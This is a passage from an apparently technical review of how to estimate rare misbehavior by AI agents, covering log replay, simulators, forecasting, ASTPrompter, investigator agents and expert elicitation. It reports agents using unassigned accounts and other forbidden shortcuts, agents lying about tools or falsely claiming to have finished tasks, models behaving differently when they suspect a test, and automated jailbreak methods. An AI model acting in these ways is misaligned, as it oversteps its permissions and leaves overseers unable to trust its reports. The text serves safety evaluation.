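That conclusion holds only for the sampled traffic, which excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, the coding agent Codex, and all traffic through the API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. A hotel's booking agent would normally run through an API, so the study probably left out most conversations between different companies' agents.

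### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside testers can't replay OpenAI's private logs. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried the same method on WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users agreed to share their chats in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Sheahan and Carroll, who both work at OpenAI, sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and had five of the company's models write a new final reply to each. They compared the rates of 19 kinds of misbehavior in these replies with those in private data. For GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the predictions were off by a factor of about three on average. Across all five models, 95% of predictions were within a factor of 11. The rates themselves span four orders of magnitude, so old public chats can at least be used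 to separate common misbehavior from rare misbehavior. Recent private data gave more accurate predictions in the OpenAI paper, which used three models, with an average error of a factor of 1.75, compared with 2.44 for WildChat.

The predictions were much worse for six categories that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agentic work, such as lying about tools or claiming to have finished a task. Errors there were about 37 times larger than in the other categories. However, they also report an average error of only 3.6 for a group of eight categories that includes these six, so a few enormous errors probably account for most of the 37.

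Even so, WildChat is unlikely to predict agentic failures well. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and in 3% the user only said hello. Such short exchanges are poor evidence of how a model will report on its work after many tool calls. The private data in the comparison also came from ChatGPT, where agentic conversations are much rarer than in Codex, so the test covers little of the kind of work that agents in an ecosystem do.

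### From one reply to a chain of agents

Replaying a recorded conversation tests only one reply from a new model, but most failures of agent ecosystems take several. Suppose the hotel's developer wants to know whether a new model will tell the booking agent "I can't find your payment" more often. Replaying old conversations can answer that, but it can't show what the booking agent would do next, because the log contains only the booking agent's responses to the old model. Testers therefore need a way to generate the booking agent's later messages, each of which is further from anything in the log.

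In early experiments, OpenAI's researchers saw no meaningful improvement from simulating several turns, but they were predicting how often single replies contain misbehavior, mostly in chats with people. When a failure requires a chain of misbehaviors, errors in the estimated rates can multiply. If it requires three separate misbehaviors and each estimate is too low by a factor of three, the estimate for the whole path is too low by a factor of 27. Separate replays also can't show whether the first misbehavior makes the second more likely.

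Testers can continue the conversation by simulating the user, but in the tests on τ²-Bench, simulated users caused a far larger share of the agent's failures than people did. Testers therefore have to choose between replaying real users, who can't react to the agent, and accepting a distorted mix of reactions from simulated ones. The query generator that Rahn and colleagues trained on real queries can't react to the agent either, because it supplies only the opening request.

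Tools may be easier to imitate than people. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a simulator for the tools that Codex uses and tests it on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with the agent. A language model generated each tool's response, with access to the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses, and read-only network services. A second model saw a real and a simulated continuation and tried to pick the real one. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, compared with 11.6% when the simulator ran without these resources.

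That is about as realistic as this test can show, but a simulator can pass the test and still be a bad disturbance model. If a hotel's agent denies one booking in a thousand, a simulator that never denies any will look real in almost every comparison, but AST will never find the double charge that starts with a denial. The copy of the code also gave the simulator correct answers to many commands, and testers would have no such copy for another company's agent.

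### Measured rates of misbehavior

Testers who have no logs can put agents into realistic situations and count what they do. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven tasks like those a remote office worker might have. Each task had an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one task, the agent had to submit a computing job before a deadline and could get it through faster by using an account it hadn't been assigned. Each model did every task three times under each of eight conditions. The agents took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

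The 5.1% figure describes hardly any particular agent, so it would be a poor estimate of the chance that another agent cheats in a disturbance model. Two Gemini models accounted for 66% of the cases, and three of the seven tasks accounted for 85%. In two of the eight conditions, the agents had permission to take the shortcut, so some of the 86 cases may not have broken a rule.

The average rate of 5.1% also depends on how often the researchers used each condition. They blocked the official route in an eighth of the runs, which raised the rate in those runs by 15.7 percentage points over the baseline condition. Without that increase, the average would have been about 3.2%, and if they had blocked the route more often, it would have been higher. Only records from real use could show how often agents find the official route blocked.

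The increase is more useful than the average because AST requires the probability of a disturbance in a given state. Suppose a payment tool times out on 5% of calls, and a timeout leaves the hotel's agent with no official way to finish. If the agent takes an improper shortcut 2% of the time normally and 17.7% of the time when blocked, the probability of a timeout followed by a shortcut is about 0.9%. With a flat shortcut rate of 5.1%, the estimate would be about 0.26%, and the search would underestimate how likely a shortcut is after a timeout.

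Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, comes closer to measuring p(x | s) directly. Broadwater sent each prompt to the same model 100 times and counted the unsafe replies. About 5.5% of replies were unsafe at temperature 0, which makes the model's choice of words as predictable as possible, and about 7.6% were unsafe at temperature 1. Each underlying rate is specific to one model, prompt and temperature, but the published figures are averages over prompts about safety and security, so 5.5% could describe a mixture of prompts that nearly always produce unsafe replies and prompts that never do.

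Testers can use the same method but measure their own rates. For example, they could send the booking agent's exact message to the hotel's agent 100 times and count the denials. If there are none, they can be 95% confident that the denial rate is below about 3%. Showing with the same confidence that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a denial, which is feasible for a single message but not for every message that AST might try.

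Rates measured in tests are useful only if agents behave the same way outside them. When OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.2 judge whether transcripts came from tests, it classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for replayed conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues tried to make their tasks realistic so that agents would be less likely to suspect a test. If agents behave better when they suspect one, a disturbance model built from tests will underestimate how often they misbehave.

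### Events that no record contains

Testers can use records to estimate the probability of kinds of behavior that the records don't contain. Suppose they sort 10,000 messages from hotel agents by kind, and 200 kinds appear exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next message is of a new kind is 200/10,000, or 2%. A slightly different sample would have missed many of the kinds seen once and included others instead, so their share of the messages indicates how much probability belongs to the kinds still missing.

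If each message has a 2% chance of being of an unseen kind, and messages are independent, a booking that takes twelve messages has about a 22% chance of including at least one of an unseen kind.

AST can't do much with this number, because the estimate covers all the unseen kinds together and doesn't show what they are or how the 2% divides among them.

Collecting more records only slowly lowers the chance that the next session will contain a new kind of failure. Li and colleagues tested their method on SWE-Chat, a public dataset of about 5,000 sessions in which people worked with coding agents. A language model found the failures, and the researchers sorted them into 538 kinds. The chance of a new kind was about 15% at first, and it took around 3,000 sessions for their upper limit on that chance to fall below 10%.

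All such estimates assume that future records will come from the same distribution as past ones. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference only if its size is known. For instance, if refunds make up 50% of the test tasks but 5% of real ones, a new failure in a refund task counts for a tenth as much as it would without the correction. They leave groups of interacting agents to future work.

Dependence between records is a serious obstacle to learning a disturbance model for an ecosystem. If all 10,000 messages came from hotel agents running one version of one model, the testers have sampled only one model version. The 2% then applies to messages from that version, and the testers can't use it to predict how the agents will behave after the next update.

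Behavior can also drift without a new model. In OpenAI's data, the rate of a typical kind of misbehavior varied more within a single deployment than between one model and the next, perhaps partly because the company adjusts the model's instructions during deployment. The researchers suggest replaying only the most recent conversations. This keeps the sample current but makes it smaller, so it contains fewer rare events.

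Kochenderfer and colleagues expected the same trouble from new types of aircraft. They proposed building a hypothetical model of each new type from flight tests and performance data, then adding it to the model learned from radar. Similarly, when the hotel's developer offers an early version of an update, testers of agents could sample its replies in the situations that matter and keep the old records for everything else. They would still have to guess how other agents will react to the new version, as Kochenderfer and colleagues had to guess how air traffic controllers would handle drones.

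### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Even if nothing drifts, a test of a thousand queries will usually miss a failure that happens once in a million queries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures from queries that haven't failed yet. A query that produced a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a harmful one, which they call its elicitation probability. They estimate it by sampling many replies or by computing the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful text.

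Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. It is also a rough forecast for the worst query in a deployment of n queries. Jones and colleagues found that it often follows a power law:

ln(1/Q(n)) ≈ C × n^(−k)

They fit the constants C and k to the ten riskiest queries in the test and then extend the curve. Suppose ln(1/Q) is 8 for the riskiest query in 100 and 4 for the riskiest in 1,000, so that it halves whenever n grows tenfold:

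| Queries (n) | ln(1/Q) | Forecast for the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 37% |

A test of 1,000 queries would cover only the first two rows and might not produce any harmful replies. But the forecast is that a deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include one that produces a harmful reply about a third of the time. Many small risks can matter as much as one large one, so the researchers also use the curve to forecast the chance that at least one reply in the deployment is harmful.

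The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. In a second set of tests, they forecast the probability of specific harmful texts. There, 72% of the forecasts were that close, but the average error was a factor of about 50, which suggests that some were very far off. The forecasts in this second set were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the queries instead of the riskiest ten. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, the method also did better than simpler ones at predicting when models would choose power-seeking answers to multiple-choice questions.

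Accuracy within a factor of ten is good for a forecast over two orders of magnitude, and could help testers decide whether a rare reply from the hotel's agent deserves attention. It would often be too coarse to rank two failures. Someone also has to name the behavior first, so the method can't forecast a kind of failure nobody has thought of.

Its main assumption is that test queries and real ones come from the same distribution. This was true by design in the experiments on dangerous substances, because the researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each substance from a single instruction and then split them into test and deployment sets. The results therefore show that the curve extends well within one artificial source of queries. But a hotel's agent receives messages from many companies' booking agents. If one of them phrases its requests in a way that reliably triggers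 a false denial, and the test contains none of its messages, the riskiest ten queries will not reflect the problem, and extending the curve further will not reveal it.

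## Using a language model's own probabilities as the score

A language model gives a probability to every next token, and multiplying the probabilities of a text's tokens gives the probability of the whole text. Jones and colleagues could therefore compute the chance of a particular harmful text without waiting for it to appear. Testers without logs could use the same calculation as a disturbance model, since it gives a value for p(x | s) for any sentence the search proposes.

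The meaning of the probability a language model gives a sentence depends on who would write the sentence. If testers have the weights of the model behind the hotel's agent, the agent's instructions and everything in its context, they can compute the exact probability that the agent sends a given reply. If the sentence would come from a user, or from an agent that runs on another model, the probability is only a proxy, because it measures how likely this language model is to write the sentence. That may differ greatly from how often a person writes it. For an update, the probability measures only how likely the model is to write a description of the update.

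### Where the probability is exact

Even in the exact case, a model's raw probabilities may not match what the agent writes, because the software around the model often changes them before it picks a token. Suppose the model gives "confirmed" 90% and "denied" 10%. At a temperature of 0.7, which favors likely tokens, "denied" falls to about 4%. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a chosen threshold and drops the rest. If that threshold is 70%, only "confirmed" is kept, and the agent never writes "denied". A tester who used the raw probabilities would score a denial at 10% in both cases.

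The probability of a whole conversation can rarely be computed exactly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for conversations of several turns. The formula uses the exact probabilities of the model under test, but a simulated user supplies the other turns, so any error in the simulator carries over into the result.

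### ASTPrompter

Hardy, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ASTPrompter*, brought AST to language models. Their system under test is a language model called the defender. A second model, the attacker, adds text to an ordinary conversation, and the defender continues it. A failure is unsafe text, as judged by a classifier called Llama Guard 3. On each turn, the attacker's reward is

α × U(reply) + ζ × U(attacker's text and reply) + γ × log p(attacker's text) / number of tokens

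where U is the classifier's probability that the text is unsafe. The second term catches exchanges whose two halves seem harmless on their own. The third is the average log probability per token, which is the negative of the log perplexity, and γ sets its weight.

The researchers train the attacker on three-turn exchanges, starting from Reddit conversations that pass a safety filter. At each turn, they sample two candidate texts, let the defender reply to both, and train the attacker to prefer the text with the higher reward.

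In the original AST, the failure bonus is so large that any run with a failure outranks any run without one. ASTPrompter's terms are closer in size. If α and ζ are both 1, the unsafety terms total at most 2. In the main results, where γ is 0.25, the attacker's log perplexities ranged from 0.84 to 7.55, so the perplexity penalty ranged from 0.21 to 1.89.

The choice of γ can therefore decide which text ranks highest. Suppose one text has unsafety terms that add up to 1.8 and a log perplexity of 6, while a milder one has 0.9 and 3. At a γ of 0.25 they score 0.3 and 0.15, so the more harmful text ranks first. At 0.5 they score −1.2 and −0.6, so the milder text ranks first. A harmless text with a log perplexity of 2 would then score −1 and also beat the more harmful one. Hardy and colleagues expect unsafety to dominate the score in practice, because a trained attacker rarely writes very improbable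 text. They varied γ from 0 to 1 and found attackers with different balances of success and likelihood.

The ASTPrompter paper reports a success rate on Llama-3.1 8B 5.1 times higher than earlier methods, with inputs 2.1 times more likely. In the detailed results, ASTPrompter drew unsafe replies in 39.0% of cases, compared with 7.4% for the best alternative, a model fine-tuned on prompts that tend to draw out toxic text. That model's text was slightly more likely than ASTPrompter's. The factor of 2.1 matches the comparison with AdvPrompter, an earlier attack method that succeeded in 5.7% of cases. All these figures come from a single training run, on a model that had not been tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests.

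Adding a likelihood term may reduce an attacker's success less than one would expect. For every method in the comparison, the more probable texts succeeded more often. But training an attacker only for unsafe outcomes made its text less probable, so the training had to reward likelihood explicitly.

### The tested model scores its own input

In ASTPrompter, the score p is the probability that the defender, which is the system under test, would generate the attacker's text. The defender computes this probability itself, whereas in other uses of AST, p describes the surroundings of the system under test.

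This score suits the researchers' purpose, because they want text that a model might drift into while continuing a conversation, partly so that developers can use it in safety training. But the score is a doubtful measure of what users do. One baseline, a set of prompts that people wrote to provoke chatbots, had an average log perplexity of 4.275, compared with 3.067 for text from the untuned model. Per token, the human prompts scored as about 3.3 times less likely. People trying to provoke a chatbot aren't typical users, but a search guided by this score would still favor text that sounds like the model over text that people have written.

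The prior also changes with the system under test. When Hardy and colleagues ran the attacker trained on Llama-3.1 8B against other models, its messages had a log perplexity of 2.07 under Qwen 7B and 3.27 under TinyLlama. Some of the gap may come from differences in tokenization and in the conversations themselves. But if the booking agent's developer switches to a new model, the disturbance model for users changes even though the users haven't. A failure could drop down the list just because the new model gives the triggering message a lower probability. Testers can avoid this by scoring all messages with a fixed third model, though its probabilities are still a stand-in for how likely users are to send those messages.

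### Dividing by length

Raw probability penalizes long messages, so ASTPrompter divides the log probability by the number of tokens. This can reverse the ranking of two messages. For example, a message of 10 tokens with a probability of 0.5 each is more probable than a message of 40 tokens with a probability of 0.6 each, but the longer message scores higher after the division.

| | Short message | Long message |
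|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 10 | 40 |
| Probability per token | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Total probability | about 10⁻³ | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Perplexity | 2 | 1.67 |

The long message has the better score per token, although the short one is about 730,000 times more likely. The reported factor of 2.1 is also per token. If two 20-token texts differ by that factor per token on average, one is about 3 million times more likely than the other.

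Averaging also lets a search hide strange text among many predictable tokens. Five unusual tokens with a probability of 0.01 each have a perplexity of 100. If the search adds 45 tokens of polite boilerplate with a probability of 0.95 each, the perplexity falls to about 1.7, even though the whole message becomes ten times less likely. Limiting the message's length reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

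Which text counts as more natural can depend on whether the score is the average token probability or the lowest one. The paper on *BLOOM-WILT*, a method for finding examples of misbehavior, compares elicitation techniques on one small model. Two of the techniques, BEAST-in and FLRT, add text to the simulated user's messages. The model's replies had a slightly higher average token probability under BEAST-in than under FLRT, by both the arithmetic and the geometric mean. But the least likely token had a probability of 2.3 in a million under BEAST-in and 4.6 in a million under FLRT. Text with an arithmetic mean of about 50% can therefore still contain a token that the model would almost never choose.

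### Working backward from a behavior

ASTPrompter looks for inputs with a high score. In *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) instead treat the search as inference from a behavior to the prompts that probably led to it. They train a language model, called an investigator, to make this inference, so that it can propose prompts for a new behavior without a new search.

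By Bayes' rule, the probability of a prompt given the behavior is proportional to the prior probability of the prompt times the chance that it produces the behavior. Suppose the hotel's agent has denied a booking, and the booking agent could have sent one of three kinds of message:

| Message | Prior | Chance of a denial | Share of denials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine request | 90% | 0.1% | 24% |
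| Old booking number | 9.9% | 2% | 52% |
| No booking number | 0.1% | 90% | 24% |

A search for the most effective trigger would return the message with no booking number, but the most probable explanation of a denial is a message with an old number. AST would also return the message with the old number, since it looks for the peak of the same distribution. Sampling from the distribution would also show the other two explanations.

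The answer depends heavily on the prior. If 1% of messages lacked a booking number instead of 0.1%, with correspondingly fewer routine requests, those messages would account for 76% of denials. Li, Chowdhury and colleagues take their prior from the target model, so they face the same question as Hardy and colleagues about whose probability the prior represents.

The investigator's training objective rewards prompts that make the behavior likely, variety among the prompts, and prompts that the target model considers probable. If the second and third terms have a weight of 1, the ideal investigator samples exactly from the Bayesian answer. With a smaller shared weight β, it raises each prompt's chance of success to the power 1/β. At a β of 0.1, the message with no booking number would get almost all the probability, because 0.9¹⁰ is about 0.35 while 0.02¹⁰ is practically zero. The weight controls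 how much the prior matters, like γ in ASTPrompter.

Ordinary training also tended to settle on one trick, such as asking the model to repeat the desired text. The researchers therefore trained a series of investigators and penalized each for using its predecessors' strategies. The method got Llama-3.1 8B to comply with every request in a subset of AdvBench and produced hallucinations 85% of the time. These success rates don't show that the investigators propose prompts in the right proportions, which testers would need to know to rank failures by likelihood.

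### The propensity bound

Training an investigator is difficult when the behavior is so rare that no prompt produces it during training, because every attempt then gets the same reward. The nonprofit research lab Transluce addresses this with the propensity bound (PRBO), which samples replies from a proposal model that shows the behavior more readily than the target model does. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) defines the reward as a score for how well a reply shows the behavior plus a correction for how likely the reply is under the target model relative to the proposal model.

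The reasoning is easiest to follow for a yes-or-no behavior and a proposal model q that always shows it. For a given prompt x, let p be the target's distribution over replies y. Then

log(rate of the behavior) ≥ average of [log p(y | x) − log q(y | x)]

where the average is over replies from q. The inequality holds because the logarithm of an average is never lower than the average of the logarithms. Suppose q gives each of two harmful replies half the time, and the target gives them 1% and 0.01% of the time. The bound is 0.2%, while the true rate is at least 1.01%. It would be tighter if q produced the two replies in the same proportions as the target. Even a loose bound gives the investigator something to improve, because the reward rises as harmful replies become less improbable under the target.

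The bound supports a claim that the target will show the behavior at least this often in response to this prompt, provided the scoring is correct and testers have sampled enough replies to estimate the average well. It can't show that a model is safe, because the true rate can be high even when the bound is low. It also doesn't account for how often anyone sends the prompt. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, a talk about Transluce's work, Schwettmann (2025) says these techniques don't give the likelihood of the situations in the real world, and suggests measuring behavior on user data or building realistic user simulators. According to Transluce's description on 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent* page, investigators guided by the bound found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm.

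*WeirdChat* (Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues, 2026), Transluce's later catalog of strange behavior, has the same limit. It lists more than 1,300 patterns from six open-weight models, such as replying in Russian to an English question about a moral dilemma. The paper estimates how often each behavior occurs by sampling many replies to the prompts that trigger it. Some behaviors appeared in 1% of replies and others in nearly all of them, but even the most frequent are rare in practice if almost nobody sends those prompts.

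In a July 2026 post, Anthropic urges similar caution about frequency estimates from its own automated audits, because the search looked for interesting failures and the scenarios often contained details tailored to particular models. The company writes that how much a failure should worry developers depends on whether a similar setup could plausibly arise in deployment.

### Recovering the original probability

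When testers know the model, the prompt and the context, they can measure rare outputs much more efficiently than by sampling from the model and waiting for one to appear. Angell and colleagues make an unsafe version of the target model by shifting its internal activations, then sample replies from that version. They correct for the change with importance sampling, as Lipkis and Agogino did for the runway problem. Each harmful reply counts as its probability under the target divided by its probability under the unsafe version, and each harmless reply counts as zero.

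Suppose a harmful reply has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the target model and 20% under the unsafe version. About 100 of 500 samples from the unsafe version will contain it, each with a weight of 0.0001/0.2 = 0.0005. The weights add up to 0.05, and dividing by 500 gives 1 in 10,000, the probability under the target. Five hundred samples from the target itself would probably contain no harmful reply. In the reported experiments, this method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

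The weights can give a misleading estimate if the altered model rarely produces a common route to the failure. Suppose 90% of the failure's 1-in-10,000 probability comes from reply A and 10% from reply B. The altered model produces B half the time but A only once in a million samples. Almost every run of 500 samples will then give an estimate of about 1 in 100,000, which is ten times too low, and all the observed weights will look stable. About one run in 2,000 will contain A and give an estimate of about 18%, which is 1,800 times too high. The estimates average to the correct probability over many runs, but a tester who does only one will almost certainly get the low estimate.

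Long outputs make the weights harder to control. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, point out that the weight of a text is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences accumulate. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 100 tokens gives a weight of nearly 14,000. They train an altered copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty for favoring particular routes to it too strongly. On events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the computation used for training. For events below 10⁻⁷ in GPT-2, a small and old model, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 on average. They used small models because checking such estimates takes an enormous number of samples. They also warn that the observed weights can't prove the altered model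 covers routes nobody has seen.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need an altered model. It pauses generation at intervals, copies the partial replies that seem to be heading towards the event, and drops some of the others. Suppose 100 partial replies each have a weight of 0.01, and one looks promising. The method might replace that one with 50 copies weighing 0.0002 each, and keep 50 of the others at 0.0198 each. If ten of the copies and none of the other replies end in failure, the estimated probability of failure is 0.002. Each group's total weight stays the same, so copying a promising reply doesn't inflate the estimate.

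In a test on an event with a reference probability of about 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, the estimates from two of the best versions averaged within about 4% of that value over 40 repetitions. But the spread between repetitions was larger than the estimate itself, and the two versions improved on plain sampling by only a factor of two. The reference probability is also not very precise, since about a million samples at that rate contain only about 13 events.

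Testers can reuse the samples after changing the definition of failure, which is a practical advantage if they expect to revise it. When Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold for counting a story as toxic, toxic stories became more than six times as common. Two methods that steer sampling towards stories that met the original threshold then gave estimates about 60% too low, while the best versions of Liu and colleagues' method were off by 1% or 2%.

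Some methods reweight a model's outputs without recovering a probability. BLOOM-WILT samples tokens that are likely both for the unmodified model and for the same model under instructions to misbehave. It excludes any token whose original probability is below a floor. This keeps the text natural, but failures containing such tokens can never be sampled, so no weighting of the samples can include them in an estimate. The method is meant to find transcripts that developers can inspect and train against, and for one model it raised the average score for encouraging self-harm from 51% to 100%.

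All the estimates in this part hold for a fixed prompt, but Angell and colleagues found that rewording a prompt can change the result enormously, even when the rewording isn't meant to trick the target. They had a language model paraphrase 309 harmful queries 25 times each. For one query to the model Phi-4, the estimated chance of a harmful reply was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst paraphrase. The exact probability for one wording is therefore of limited use until testers know how often users choose each wording, and they again need a stand-in for that frequency.

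### Training text is not a record of events

A language model learns its probabilities from text, and people don't write about events in proportion to how often they happen. Hardly anyone posts about a hotel booking that went through, while a double charge can lead to a complaint, a long argument and a news story. A model trained on that text might give a denied booking a probability of 5% when the hotel's agent denies only 0.2% of bookings. Further training to be a helpful assistant changes the probabilities again, for reasons unrelated to how often bookings are denied.

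Better estimation methods don't correct a poor choice of input distribution. The Alignment Research Center's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* defines its task as estimating the probability that a model's output has some property when the inputs come from a distribution D. The testers supply D, so even a perfect method gives only the probability under that D. Scoring the exact wording of messages adds a further distortion, because the high-entropy details in real messages make ordinary events look improbable.

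A language model's probabilities are much more informative than a uniform distribution over strings. The model gives gibberish a very low probability, and after a payment timeout it assigns a higher probability to a request to try again than to a recipe for soup. That may be enough to exclude absurd disturbances. Ranking a denied booking against a timeout is harder, because the two probabilities must be right relative to each other.

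### Checking the stand-in against logs

Testers who have some logs can measure how far a language model's probabilities are from real frequencies. They should compare events rather than sentences. For example, they could have the model reply to 10,000 logged messages and count how many replies deny the booking. If the model denies 500 bookings and the real hotel agent denied 20 in its replies to the same messages, the model's rate is 25 times too high. The testers can then divide the model's probability of a denial by 25, or fine-tune the model on the logs and check it again on newer ones.

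A model can give the logged messages a high probability on average and still be badly wrong about rare ones. Suppose the real denial rate is 1 in 1,000 and the model puts it at 1 in a million. If the model is otherwise perfect, this error lowers its average log probability by only about 0.006 per message, which would be easy to overlook. But AST would score every path that contains a denial 1,000 times too low.

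This kind of check works best for common events. To measure a rate of 1 in 10,000 with a standard error of 20% of the rate, testers need about 25 cases, or 250,000 records. For a rate of 1 in 10 million, they would need 250 million records. Public collections such as WildChat also contain few messages between agents.

A looser check is whether the model ranks events correctly by probability. If it rates timeouts as more likely than denials and denials as more likely than cancellations, and the logs show the same order, testers have some reason to trust its ranking of similar events that are too rare to count. They have less reason to trust a correction factor estimated from common events when they apply it to rare ones. The same model can overstate the probability of denials by a factor of 25 because people complain about them online, and understate the probability of a fault in a payment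 tool that nobody has written about.

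## Eliciting probabilities from experts

The engineers who run a payment tool probably know what goes wrong with it, even if nobody has written about its faults. Elicitation is a structured procedure for turning such knowledge into probabilities. Risk analysts have used it for nuclear plants and volcanoes, where the events that matter happen too rarely for them to estimate probabilities from past frequencies.

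### How an elicitation runs

Suppose testers want to know how often the hotel's agent denies a real booking after a payment timeout. They would typically take five steps:

1. **Define the event.** The testers fix the agent's version, the wording of the request and what counts as a denial. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, recommend describing a thought experiment. Here it could be sending the agent 100,000 such requests and counting the denials.
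2. **Ask for quantiles.** Each expert gives a median and two outer values, with a 5% chance that the truth is below the lower one and a 5% chance that it is above the upper one. One expert might answer 10, 100 and 1,000 denials.
3. **Fit a distribution.** A lognormal curve matches these three answers.
4. **Give feedback.** The testers tell the expert what the curve implies, such as a 1 in 20 chance that the agent denies more than 1% of requests. The expert can then revise the answers.
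5. **Combine the experts.** The testers merge the distributions by a formula, or the experts agree on one.

AST needs a single probability for each disturbance. This should be the mean of the expert's distribution rather than the median, because the mean is the chance that the next request ends in a denial. Here the mean is about 0.27%, or 2.7 times the median. The gap grows with the expert's uncertainty.

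### The Sheffield framework

*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (Williams, Wilson and Wilson, 2020) describes the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), in which experts combine their views through discussion. A facilitator trains the experts on a practice problem, and the experts declare their interests and the evidence they rely on. Each expert privately gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and quartiles. The group then sees all the curves fitted to these values and discusses the differences. If the experts can't agree, the facilitator asks what a rational, impartial observer of the discussion would believe.

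Discussion among experts can expose a misunderstanding that combining their answers with a formula would hide. Williams and colleagues asked three specialists ten questions about motor neuron disease, all with known answers. One specialist's answers differed sharply from the others' on the four questions that asked for cases per 100,000 people instead of percentages. The specialists' views moved closer together after they talked. People who test agents can expect the same difficulty, because they also need answers such as "3 in 100,000" for rare disturbances.

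### Cooke's classical model

The mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model replaces discussion with a test. Experts answer seed questions, whose true answers the analysts know or will soon learn, and the analysts weight each expert by the results. If an expert's quantiles are accurate, 5% of true answers should fall below the lower value, 45% between it and the median, 45% between the median and the upper value, and 5% above. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, gives the statistic that measures the departure from these shares:

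T = 2N × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ / pₖ)

Here N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that fell in range k, and pₖ is the share that should have. The accuracy score is the probability, under a chi-squared distribution, that an accurate expert would get a T at least this large.

Suppose two experts answer ten questions. For the first, the four ranges contain 1, 4, 5 and 0 true answers, which gives an accuracy score of about 0.68. The second is overconfident and gets 3, 2, 2 and 3, for a score of about 0.002. The model multiplies accuracy by an information score, which is higher for narrower distributions. Even if the second expert's information score is twice as high, the first expert gets more than 99% of the weight. Analysts can also set a cutoff below which an expert gets no weight.

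### How well the weights work

In early tests of the model, Cooke's weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 cases. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that these tests used the same seed questions and the same formula that had set the weights. In *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, Clemen (2008) asked how the method performs on other questions. In reply, Cooke (2008) called this the most important issue Clemen had raised.

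Cooke and colleagues later tested Cooke's weights on 49 studies involving 530 experts. They set the weights using 80% of each study's seed questions and scored the combined forecasts on the rest. Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 42 studies, and their combined score was typically about 1.6 times as high. This is good evidence that the weights carry over to similar questions.

However, the advantage of Cooke's weights came from narrower distributions. Average accuracy on the held-out questions was 0.43 with Cooke's weights and 0.54 with equal weights. Testers looking for rare failures may prefer the wider distributions that equal weights produce, because an overly narrow distribution can leave out the disturbance they are trying to find.

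The weights can also be unstable. In a study of ice sheets, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for every possible choice of 13 of the 16 seed questions. Eight experts received weight at least once, and the weights of seven of them ranged from 0 to 100%, depending on the choice. In the study by Williams and colleagues, the specialist who struggled with the four questions about cases per 100,000 got no weight. Without those questions, the specialist would have had the largest weight, 45%.

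Clemen also asked whether the model encourages experts to report their beliefs honestly. In the example above, the expert with one miss in ten scored 0.68, but an expert with no misses and five answers on each side of the median would score only 0.55. An expert who knows little could therefore do well on accuracy by giving nine ranges too wide to miss and one absurd range. The wide ranges would lower the information score, but that score varies much less between experts. *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data* (Nane and Cooke, 2024) defends the accuracy score as consistent with the theory of honest scoring for sets of answers, rather than for each answer separately.

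About three-quarters of the 530 experts fail a standard test of accuracy at the 5% level, many because they gave ranges that were too narrow. In Nane and Cooke's data, which contain 6,761 forecasts from the same studies, the true answers fall too often in the extreme percentiles.

The true share of poorly calibrated experts may be lower than three-quarters, because the test assumes that the seed questions are independent. Analysts often ask about the same quantity in several regions or years, so one surprise can make many of an expert's answers inaccurate. In Calleo's simulations, the test rejected up to 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%.

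### The pooling rule

Suppose one expert gives a disturbance a probability of 10⁻² and another gives it 10⁻⁶. The arithmetic mean is about 5 × 10⁻³, and the geometric mean is 10⁻⁴. If this disturbance always causes a failure and another failure has a probability of 10⁻³, AST will return the disturbance if we use the arithmetic mean and the other failure if we use the geometric mean.

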